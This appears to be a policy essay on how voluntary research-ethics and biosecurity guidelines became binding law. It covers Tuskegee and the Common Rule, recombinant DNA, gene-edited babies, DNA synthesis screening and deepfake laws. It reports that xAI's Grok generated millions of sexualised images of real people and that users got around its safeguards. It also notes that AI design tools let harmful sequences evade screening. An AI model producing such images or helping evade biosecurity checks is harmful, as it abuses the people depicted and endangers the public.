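In August 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted 16 of 23 Nazi doctors and officials tried over medical crimes, including experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Their judgment listed ten conditions for acceptable experiments, starting with the subject's voluntary consent, which became known as the Nuremberg Code. In 1964 the World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, which set out similar principles for doctors everywhere.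 Neither text provided for anyone to check on later researchers or penalise them.

The US Public Health Service was already running a study that violated these principles. According to the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the study began in Alabama in 1932 with 600 Black men, 399 of whom had syphilis. Researchers did not obtain the men's informed consent. They told the men they were treating them for "bad blood" and offered free medical exams, meals and burial insurance. Penicillin was becoming widely available by 1943, but the researchers never offered it because they wanted to record how the disease developed without treatment. The study continued for 25 years after the Nuremberg judgment.

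In 1969 the Centers for Disease Control, which had taken over the Tuskegee study, asked a panel of medical experts whether to continue it. EBSCO's *Newspaper Breaks Story of Abuses in Tuskegee Syphilis Study* reports that only one member argued for treating the surviving men. Peter Buxtun, a former employee of the health service, then leaked the story, which appeared in print on 25 July 1972. By that time 28 men had died of syphilis and 100 of complications, 40 wives had caught the disease and 19 children had been infected at birth, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Officials ended the study that November. This history fits Mittelstadt's view that principles influence doctors only when institutions back them.

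The U.S. *National Research Act* became law on 12 July 1974. It required any institution seeking a federal health grant for research on people to show that it had set up an institutional review board, a committee that reviews such research to protect its subjects. The health department had 240 days to write the regulations, and it already had a text to build on. Since 1966, the Public Health Service had required committee review of the research it funded, but only as a policy, which had not stopped the Tuskegee study. The department turned that policy into a regulation in May 1974, six weeks before the act became law.

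Congress also created a commission to work out the ethical principles behind the rules. It had 11 members, at most five of whom could be researchers in the field, so researchers could not outvote everyone else. Whenever the commission made a recommendation, the department had 60 days to publish it and another 180 to decide whether to act on it. If officials refused, they had to publish their reasons, so they couldn't quietly let a proposal lapse. Liu wants governments to plan the move from soft to hard law in advance, and this procedure is a good example of how to do it. The 2026 Joint Commitment has no such deadlines.

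The commission's Belmont Report of April 1979 named respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice as its three principles. The department revised its regulations in light of the report in 1981. More than a dozen federal departments and agencies later adopted a common version, known as the Common Rule, on 18 June 1991, according to HHS, the health department's successor.

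The current text, HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), relies on control of federal money. An institution promises in writing to comply. A non-exempt study may not start until the board has approved it and the institution has certified the approval to the agency funding it. The agency can suspend or end its support if an institution "has materially failed to comply". When judging later applications, it can also consider a researcher's past failures to protect subjects, even in studies that federal rules didn't cover.

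The penalty can be severe. In July 2001 the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the rule for HHS, suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University for several days after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study. The suspension affected many researchers who had nothing to do with the death. Penalties this broad give colleagues and administrators a strong reason to watch one another. But the university's review board had approved the study, so a required review can still miss a danger.

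Enforcement also depends on a small office with uncertain political support. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that the government dismissed OHRP's director, Molly Klote, in July 2025 after only six months in the job. The office was still handling incident reports the following spring, according to its *April/May Newsletter* (2026).

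The Common Rule covers only research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates. Drug companies need approval from the FDA, which has its own rules on consent and review, but a company that experiments on its own users with its own money may need no outside review. In 2012 Facebook altered what nearly 700,000 users saw in their news feeds to study the effect on their emotions. It didn't have to follow the Common Rule because it was a private company.

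People have known about this gap from the beginning. The 1974 act required the commission to study whether subjects of unregulated research needed protection. A bill in Congress, the *Human Research Subject Protections Act of 2000*, would have applied the Common Rule to research regardless of who funded it. Ghose reported in *An Overhaul for Human Research?* that the government proposed in 2011 to cover privately funded studies at institutions that received public money. The final revision left that change out.

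A more important limit for AI misuse is that the Common Rule protects the living people a researcher studies, not people someone might later harm with the results. Under the rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge as a risk of the research. Urbina's team studied molecules on a computer, so the project would not have needed a board's approval even if a federal agency had paid for it.

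### The cost of ethics review

Many researchers complain that review boards cause delay and paperwork without making anyone safer. A well-known example is a project that Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins led in Michigan's intensive care units. In 2006 his team reported that bloodstream infections had fallen sharply after doctors began following a short checklist when they inserted catheters. The next year, OHRP decided that the project should have had full board review and patients' consent, and the researchers stopped collecting data. After protests, the office let the work resume in early 2008. Checking that doctors wash their hands carries little risk, but delaying the spread of a method that prevents infections could lead to deaths. Nobody can identify the patients who die because of a delay, so boards rarely get blamed for those deaths.

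There is also little evidence about the benefits. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 studies of American boards in 2011 and found that boards differed in how long they took and what they decided, sometimes when reviewing the same research. None of the studies measured how well boards protected people. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, was still recommending that officials look for ways to measure this.

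Defenders of review boards reply that a lack of evidence for a benefit doesn't show that there is none. A fair test would need similar research without review, which few people would now permit. Boards may also do the most good by deterring researchers from proposing studies they know a board would refuse. Researchers wronged the men at Tuskegee by deceiving them as well as by leaving them untreated, and a board that makes sure people know what they are agreeing to protects a right even if it doesn't reduce injuries.

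These are good reasons to keep reviewing dangerous or deceptive studies, but they don't justify giving a survey the same scrutiny as a drug trial. The government has partly accepted this. The revised Common Rule drops repeat reviews for some low-risk studies, and since January 2020 most American studies run at several sites have had to use a single review board instead of one per site.

### Recombinant DNA

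In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that a harmless gut bacterium might pick up a cancer gene and escape. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to consider writing guidelines.

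About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after Berg's letter, when nobody was known to have fallen ill from recombinant DNA.

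Laboratories that take NIH money have to follow its biosafety rules, which are still called guidelines. The version that NIH (2024) issued sorts microbes into four groups by how dangerous they are to healthy adults, and sorts experiments by who must approve them. Some experiments are exempt, while others need approval from the institution's biosafety committee before they begin. A few also need approval from NIH, such as cloning a toxin so potent that less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight would typically kill half of those exposed.

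If a laboratory breaks the rules, NIH can suspend, limit or end its funding for the project and for other recombinant DNA work at the institution. It can also require the institution to get NIH approval before starting any such project. An institution that receives NIH money for this kind of research faces these penalties even if somebody else paid for the offending work, so it can't avoid the guidelines by finding a private sponsor for one risky experiment.

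An early breach involved both the rules on DNA and those on human subjects. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients in Israel and Italy with cells he had altered with recombinant DNA, without his university's approval. He lost several research grants and gave up a senior post at the university, but only after he had treated both patients.

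NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as experience showed that most of the feared dangers were small, and later exempted many common experiments. It can amend the guidelines without an act of Congress, and the current version lists more than 25 amendments between July 1994 and September 2024. Precautions that turned out to be stricter than necessary therefore did limited damage, which is close to what Collingridge recommended.

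NIH had less control over private companies. In 1977 Congress considered several bills that would have extended the NIH guidelines to everyone doing recombinant DNA research, but passed none. That year the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had laboratories, passed an ordinance requiring all such research in the city to follow the guidelines, whoever paid for it. Elsewhere, companies without NIH money could choose whether to follow them.

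NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards that might endanger human health, including natural microbes and toxins. Institutions could not do any research the policy covers until NIH had approved their written assurances, which would last up to four years. They would also have to publish their incident reports. According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), one committee member could approve lower-risk work, such as experiments with well-understood cell lines, on behalf of the whole committee. The current guidelines don't allow this.

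The new policy would apply to any institution with NIH funding but remain voluntary for everyone else. It would cover only laboratory work. If a company used AI to design a new toxin, the policy would not apply until somebody tried to make the toxin in the laboratory of an NIH-funded institution.

Asilomar is an imperfect precedent for preventing misuse, because its organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. They were concerned with accidents, which threatened the scientists as well as their neighbours. That risk gave scientists a personal reason to follow safety rules, which someone who wants to spread a new disease would not have.

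### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, China, announced that he had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to produce twin girls immune to HIV. *Man sentenced for illegal medical practice* (Zhang, 2019) reports that the announcement provoked an outcry and an immediate official investigation. Scientists objected that nobody knew whether the technique was safe, that doctors had simpler ways to prevent infection, and that the girls might pass the changes on to their children.

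Since 2003, the Chinese health ministry's technical standards for fertility treatment had banned genetic manipulation of human eggs, sperm and embryos for reproduction. A clinic that broke the standards risked administrative penalties, but no crime in Chinese law specifically covered implanting edited embryos.

Prosecutors therefore used an older law against practising medicine illegally. A Shenzhen court convicted the researcher and two colleagues on 30 December 2019. He received three years in prison and a 3 million yuan fine (about $430,000), according to Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that one colleague received two years in prison and a 1 million yuan fine, and the other a suspended 18-month sentence. By then a second woman had given birth to a third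 edited baby.

The court found that the men had deliberately violated national regulations and basic scientific and medical ethics. But the offence also depended on their lack of medical qualifications. DW's *China jails scientists for gene-edited babies* (2019) quotes the finding that they "did not have the proper certification to practice medicine". A licensed doctor who did the same thing might have been much harder to convict of that crime.

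China's legislature closed this gap on 26 December 2020 with an amendment to the criminal law that took effect the following March. It is now a crime for anyone, doctor or not, to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. The penalty is a fine and up to three years in prison in serious cases, or three to seven years in especially serious ones. The three-year maximum for serious cases matches the sentence the Shenzhen court had already imposed. The amendment mainly changed who could be convicted and made the ban much easier to find in the law.

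The new crime applies only once an edited embryo is implanted, so it doesn't cover a scientist who only edits embryos in a dish. It also relies on deterrence. Ethics committees are supposed to check the work beforehand, but the court found that the researcher had forged the ethics review documents. Officials or hospital staff could have detected the forgery by contacting the committee that supposedly approved the work. A check that relies on documents from the applicant offers little more protection than taking the applicant's word.

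### What made the guidelines binding

| | Research on people | Recombinant DNA | Edited embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| What led to the binding rule? | Press reports about Tuskegee, July 1972 | Scientists' own warning, July 1974 | The announcement of edited twins, November 2018 |
| Was there a text to build on? | Yes, the health service's policy on committee review | Partly; the Asilomar conference agreed the main points | Yes, the ministry's ban of 2003 |
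| When did it become binding? | May to July 1974 | June 1976 | Adopted December 2020, in force March 2021 |
| What gives it force? | Federal funding | NIH funding | Prison and fines |
| Who checks before the work starts? | The institution's review board | The institution's biosafety committee, and sometimes NIH | An ethics committee, under separate rules |
| What does it miss? | Most privately funded research that needs no federal approval | Institutions without NIH money | Editing without implantation |

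All three rules came about two years after pressure began. Having a text ready probably helped, because officials could argue about details instead of starting from nothing. But a text wasn't enough without pressure. The Nuremberg Code had existed for 25 years when the Tuskegee study ended, and the Chinese ban for 15 when somebody openly broke it. In both cases, the pressure came from a scandal over research that harmed people who had no say in it.

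Recombinant DNA research avoided that harm for reasons that may be hard to repeat. The leading scientists raised the alarm themselves before any harm had occurred, and most of the relevant American laboratories depended on one funder, which could impose conditions on its grants without new legislation. Binding private companies would have required Congress to act, and the bills prompted by the same fears failed.

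This limits Asilomar's usefulness as a model for AI. The largest AI developers pay for their own research, so the government can't control them by withholding grants, although it can still use its power as a customer. Funding conditions could work much better for the academics who build most biological AI models, and American officials have tried a similar approach with buyers of synthetic DNA.

Funding conditions and criminal law also stop different people. A university that wants to keep its grants will usually set up a committee and make researchers wait for its decision, so the rule takes effect before an experiment begins. Somebody with private money can ignore that rule but is still subject to criminal law, which usually applies after the act. Cline and He Jiankui both avoided the committees that should have reviewed their work, and they were punished too late to protect the people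 they experimented on.

The three histories are not evidence of how often guidelines become law, since each is well known partly because its guidelines did. They are also weak evidence about people who want to cause harm. The Tuskegee doctors put their research ahead of their patients, and He Jiankui apparently expected admiration. In each case, colleagues knew at least part of what was being done. A person who secretly misuses an AI model has no grant to lose and needs no committee's approval, so a similar rule would have to bind the developer or supplier that the person depends on.

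## How gene synthesis screening became a condition of funding

Gene synthesis companies are suppliers of this kind. A customer sends a genetic sequence over the internet, and the company makes the matching DNA or RNA (together known as nucleic acids) and ships it back. Most customers are drug companies, universities and contract laboratories, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). They use synthetic DNA for basic research and to develop vaccines and drugs. Some laboratories buy a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on site.

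A company that screens its orders checks both the order and the customer. Software compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", meaning DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, an expert decides whether to fill the order, ask more questions or refuse. The company also confirms who the customer is and, for a worrying sequence, whether they have a legitimate use for it. A virologist at a known vaccine institute will usually pass, but an unknown customer who gives only a home address should not.

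### Why screening appeals to people who disagree about AI

Gene synthesis screening has become the main practical answer to the fear that AI will help someone make a biological weapon. Mehta and Hopkins call synthesis the key chokepoint because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material. Screening at that point works whichever AI model the customer used, including an open-weight model that no developer can monitor.

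Screening may also be cheap enough to satisfy people who disagree about the danger. The sceptic in the earlier example rejected a $100 million rule that would prevent only $20 million of expected loss a year, but should accept a screening rule that prevented the same loss for $10 million.

Some experts still doubt the value of screening. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe one school of thought that considers the requirements largely performative, because universities and funders already oversee the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. Others argue that buying DNA is only the first step in a long process that takes practical skill, which fits the 2025 laboratory trial in which few novices completed the core tasks. These are good reasons to expect only a modest benefit, though that may be enough to justify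 screening if it costs little.

### Two decades of voluntary screening

Concern about the misuse of gene synthesis predates modern AI. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook, New York, announced that they had made poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, and one of them called the work a warning about terrorism. Two years later Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a sentence of 25 years to life. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one used in the smallpox vaccine, and DNA companies feared that an innocent sale might make them accomplices.

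In 2006 a Guardian reporter invented a company and had a small fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. He had consulted scientists to make the fragment as harmless as possible. His article showed that many companies did not always screen their orders, and Epstein and colleagues think the industry probably took it as a warning about its reputation. As with the nuclear operators, one DNA company's mistake could hurt them all.

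Competition nearly weakened the industry's safeguards in 2009. One group of companies was finishing a code of conduct under which experts would examine suspicious orders. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, instead proposed an automatic check against a preselected list that they would keep updating, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. After criticism, they dropped the idea within months. That November they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol required an expert to review every worrying match. The episode counts in favour of voluntary guidelines, because criticism alone stopped companies from competing to cut safeguards.

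The government could have made screening a funding condition much earlier. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended mandatory common standards and proposed tying research grants to the use of companies that met them. A group of officials from several agencies preferred voluntary guidelines, because these would be easier to update and wouldn't require a new regulator.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its screening guidelines in October 2010. They were the first from any national government, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. They advised companies to check customers' identities and compare orders with the pathogens and toxins that American law already controlled. Some commenters had asked HHS to supply a wider database, but the department replied that nobody could yet define the dangerous sequences objectively.

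A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, found widespread compliance with the voluntary guidance. That is one of the better records for a voluntary guideline, though it doesn't show how much the guidance added to what companies already did. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major companies commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Epstein and colleagues cite interviews with 18 companies that also found varied screening methods, which the interviewers blamed on a lack of standardised oversight.

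Cost is one reason for the uneven record. The price of synthetic DNA has fallen steadily but the cost of an expert's time has not, so screening takes a growing share of the revenue from each order. Free screening software now helps, though a company still needs someone to investigate difficult cases. One such system, SecureDNA, encrypts both the order and the database, which protects customers' trade secrets and stops anyone from reading the database as a guide to dangerous sequences.

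Updating the guidelines also took longer than their supporters had hoped. The White House began a review in 2018 and let it lapse. HHS restarted it in 2020 and published the new version in October 2023, 13 years after the first. The new version added advice for customers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines, and covered dangerous sequences from organisms that the law didn't already control.

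Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the 2010 guidance and argued against stricter oversight. But in 2021 she testified for a Maryland bill that would have required DNA companies to obtain certification, with penalties of up to $1,000 a day for operating without it. A trade group objected that the matter needed a federal rule rather than a patchwork of state laws, and the bill never reached a floor vote. In 2022, California passed a narrower law that requires its state university system to adopt guidance on buying from companies with safeguards.

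### The framework that relied on sellers' word

AI gave the US government a new reason to act on gene synthesis screening. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, called for a screening framework and directed funding agencies to make following it a condition of their grants. The White House published the framework in April 2024 and revised it that September. From 26 April 2025, anyone with federal life sciences funding was to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from companies that followed the framework.

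A company could qualify by stating that it complied, either on a public website or directly to the customer and the funding agency, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024). Twist Bioscience, a large DNA manufacturer, did this in one sentence on its *Regulatory and Quality Information* page, where it "attests that the company adheres to all requirements" in the framework. Twist may well have met them all, but a careless company could have written the same sentence without meeting them.

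Biden's order had directed NIST, the federal standards institute, to write specifications and develop ways to assess compliance, and the Department of Homeland Security to design tests. Neither had finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the funding condition was due to take effect, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He also asked for a strategy to extend screening beyond federally funded research. Officials missed the deadlines for both. Researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they were unsure which rules still applied, and some thought the 2023 guidance had lapsed as well.

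During this gap, a team that included Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could help harmful sequences escape some screening software. An update to the screening tools then caught most of these sequences.

### AI companies ask for a mandate

In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft AI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory (Quartz, 2026). Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, counted 69 signatories in its newsletter (NSCEB, 2026).

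GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) is fairly careful about the danger. The signatories wrote that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, but that the evidence on present threats was "genuinely mixed". They stressed that the case for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". One signatory was Sayash Kapoor, according to Berkman Klein Center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). He is one of the researchers who want evidence of AI's added danger before governments restrict open models.

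They also asked Congress to make companies record their orders, so that investigators could trace a dangerous sequence that had passed the first check. Such records may deter a buyer who expects to be found, though they can't stop a sale once the order has passed the check.

The AI companies were asking Congress to regulate a different industry. DNA companies and their customers bear the cost of screening, and a mandate wouldn't delay any AI models. The letter is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would welcome equally strict rules for themselves. But leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed it, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They had a commercial reason to sign, because companies that already pay for screening would no longer have to compete with rivals that don't.

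### The policy of November 2026

The White House acted before Congress, issuing the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Its requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, the last in October 2027.

| | 2010 guidance | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | No one | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences funding |
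| To what exactly? | Nothing; it advises sellers to check orders and customers | Buying only from sellers that say they follow the framework | Buying only from suppliers on an official list |
| Who checks? | The seller | The seller, by self-attestation | NIST tests screening tools and suppliers; HHS keeps the list |
| What does a breach cost? | Nothing | Funding, in principle | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility and possible liability for fraud |
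| Does it act before the harm? | Yes, if the seller chooses to screen | Yes, if the seller's statement is true | Yes, before the supplier ships the order |

The policy applies directly to funded researchers, but it also affects the companies that sell them synthetic DNA, because these researchers are valuable customers. A company that wants their business has to qualify as an "Adherent Supplier". According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, such a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with a tool that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

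Much of the new policy's content comes from the industry's own protocol. In 2009, the IGSC asked its members to keep screening records for eight years, and HHS recommended the same period in 2010. The 2024 framework required only three years, but the new policy restores the eight-year period and makes it a condition of selling to funded researchers.

The larger change is that NIST will write the screening standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both the tools and the suppliers. A shared list should make companies' decisions more consistent, since they have had to settle many borderline cases themselves. HHS and the Department of Agriculture will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Direct testing of suppliers is also much harder to defeat with false paperwork than the kind of ethics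 check that He Jiankui passed with forged documents.

Verified screening tools will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. Benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

As with the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, one researcher's breach can count against a whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Under that law, whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money it recovers. A laboratory employee who knows a colleague has bought from an unapproved supplier could therefore have a financial reason to report it.

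Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on *Science*'s coverage.

### What the policy leaves out

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts the share of American human-pathogen research without federal funding at about 25 per cent. Someone planning an attack is also unlikely to buy the DNA with federal grant money. The policy will therefore prevent misuse mainly if it leads suppliers to screen all their customers.

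Many suppliers may find it cheaper to screen every order than to treat customers differently. Suppose a company fills 100,000 orders a year, 70,000 of them for funded researchers, and screening costs $2 an order. Screening the other 30,000 orders would cost $60,000, so the company would save money by screening them all if it would otherwise spend more than that on working out who was paying for each order. But a company with 100,000 private orders and no funded customers would save $200,000 by screening none of them, and could use the savings to undercut its rivals.

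The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the policy's preamble recognises this competition. The policy encourages screening of all orders but provides no way to enforce it. It applies only to newly sold benchtop machines, though manufacturers can choose to offer to replace or buy back older ones.

NIST's duties are also "subject to the availability of funding", and the White House did not provide matching funds. Endy warned that NIST had a great deal to do in a short time. If it can't test the screening tools properly, the official list will offer little more assurance than self-attestation did. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who also welcomed the policy, expects it to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers.

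A later president could also revise or revoke the policy, as Trump did with Biden's AI order. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned of "policy whiplash between administrations" in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). Companies have less reason to invest in screening if they think the requirement may disappear after an election, and only a statute would remove most of that uncertainty.

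Gronvall supports screening but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, and points out that making DNA from scratch is not the only way to alter a pathogen.

### Pending laws in the United States and abroad

Two bills in Congress would extend screening to private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on 29 January 2026. It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to American customers to screen orders and verify customers, whoever funds the work. The Commerce Department would draw up the list of sequences of concern. AEI, a conservative think tank, reports that the bill also provides for audits and adversarial testing, in which testers try to get past a company's checks.

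The House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills have bipartisan support, but neither had become law by early December. Several earlier screening bills failed to become law despite similar support. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors of the two current bills to combine them and aim for passage early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. It suggests then giving the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules and having it review them every two years.

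Large manufacturers have endorsed legislation for the whole American market, which raises the risk that they will shape rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Mehta and Hopkins think clear public standards and competition among outside screening firms would reduce that risk, because a small manufacturer could buy screening instead of building its own system.

Outside the United States, Britain published voluntary guidance for sellers and users of synthetic DNA in October 2024. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 goes further than the American funding condition, because it would require every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to carry out screening. Member states would audit companies according to risk, and fines could reach 5 per cent of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. New Zealand's Gene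 Technology Bill would also make screening compulsory, but by March 2026 it had stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms.

American demand could spread screening to countries that do not require it by law. Buyers in the United States account for about 30 to 40 per cent of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide. A foreign company that wants federally funded customers will have to meet American standards. China has no national screening guidance, but large Chinese manufacturers such as BGI have joined the IGSC and say they screen orders.

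This influence is weaker where companies sell mostly to local customers. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without saying so. Zakaria and colleagues found that the usual obstacle in poorer countries was that governments had not yet considered screening, rather than opposition to it.

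## How pledges against sexual deepfakes became bans

Nobody is known to have used AI to help carry out the kind of attack that DNA screening is meant to prevent, but sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people naked or in sexual acts, already have a great many victims. In a speech in London before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Vice President Kamala Harris called image-based sexual abuse an urgent threat that AI was making worse, according to the White House (2024). By early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models had added considerably to the danger.

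### The pledges of September 2024

On 12 September 2024 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six promised to source their training data responsibly and safeguard it from image-based sexual abuse. All except Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects web pages, also promised to stress-test their models during development. The same five said they would remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model", according to ABC News' *Tech companies commit to fighting harmful AI sexual imagery*.

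Removing nude images from training data can help because a model trained on few of them draws naked bodies badly. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on nude images. The pledge also let each company decide when removal was appropriate, and set no penalty for companies that chose never to remove the images.

xAI, Google, Meta and Stability AI, where the pledge would have mattered most, did not sign it. Anthropic and Cohere signed, but they gave up very little because neither sold an image generator.

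### Millions of images in under two weeks

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's Grok to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually. Grok's account posted the results publicly. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

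The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, arrived at a higher figure because it looked at 11 days and included men and children. Its researchers used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million. They counted 12,995, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share of the full set is about 3 million images, and the CCDH estimated that 23,000 of them showed children.

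With a sample that large, chance could shift the estimate of 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is less certain because it implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so the true number could easily be between 18,000 and 28,000. A bigger problem is deciding what counts as sexualised. Many users asked for bikinis, but most laws on sexual deepfakes cover only nudity or sexual acts, so an unknown share of these images would be legal even under some of the bans that followed.

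X restricted the feature on 14 January 2026, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app continued to digitally undress people. xAI says it forbids users to make nude deepfakes of people who haven't consented. In July, after the images had been public for months, it began suing users who had allegedly got around Grok's safeguards, much as Contractor and colleagues had imagined developers enforcing their licences.

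### Punishing publishers and clearing platforms

The United States already had a federal law against publishing sexual deepfakes when Grok's account was posting them. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, and its criminal provisions took effect immediately. Senators had introduced the bill three months before the White House pledges, so the bill didn't result from them.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* lists what prosecutors must prove when the victim is an adult. The image must appear to show an identifiable person in a sexually explicit way, without that person's consent, and must not be a matter of public concern. The publisher must also have intended harm or caused it. Offenders face up to two years in prison.

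The Act does not make it a crime to create such an image and keep it private. It is also hard to apply to the Grok episode, because users asked for the pictures but Grok's account posted them, so it is debatable who published them.

Platforms had another year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have had to give people a way to report intimate images published without their consent. They must remove an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

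The Act's 48-hour deadline is fast by court standards but slow compared with how quickly AI can generate images. At the CCDH's estimated rate of 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok would have produced about 547,000 more in the time X had to remove one. The victim also has to find the image first. And the Act pushes platforms to remove too much, because they risk a fine for leaving up a disputed picture but are protected from liability if they remove a lawful one in good faith.

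Prosecutors have begun to use the criminal provisions. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by NCOSE, an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, reports the first conviction, a guilty plea in April 2026 by a man who had also harassed his victims by phone and online. In June the US government seized two domains that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. Italian police had alerted the American authorities, who shared evidence with France, where police arrested a suspect in Nice. Such cooperation can reach offenders abroad, but few victims who are not public figures could expect that much work on their behalf.

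The FTC enforces the platforms' duties. In May its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 large companies, including X, Meta and Alphabet. The agency then warned 12 websites that offered "nudify" tools, advising them to comply immediately but noting that its letter was not "a formal determination" that they had broken the law. The Act doesn't ban the tools, so a site could comply by adding a removal form and keep selling them. In September the agency was still inviting complaints about platforms that missed the deadline, and by early December it had apparently not sued any of them.

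### Europe's ban on unsafe tools

European legislators decided to regulate the tools themselves by adding a ban to a pending law meant to simplify the EU's AI Act and delay parts of it. Negotiators agreed on the text on 7 May 2026, four months after the Grok episode. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026).

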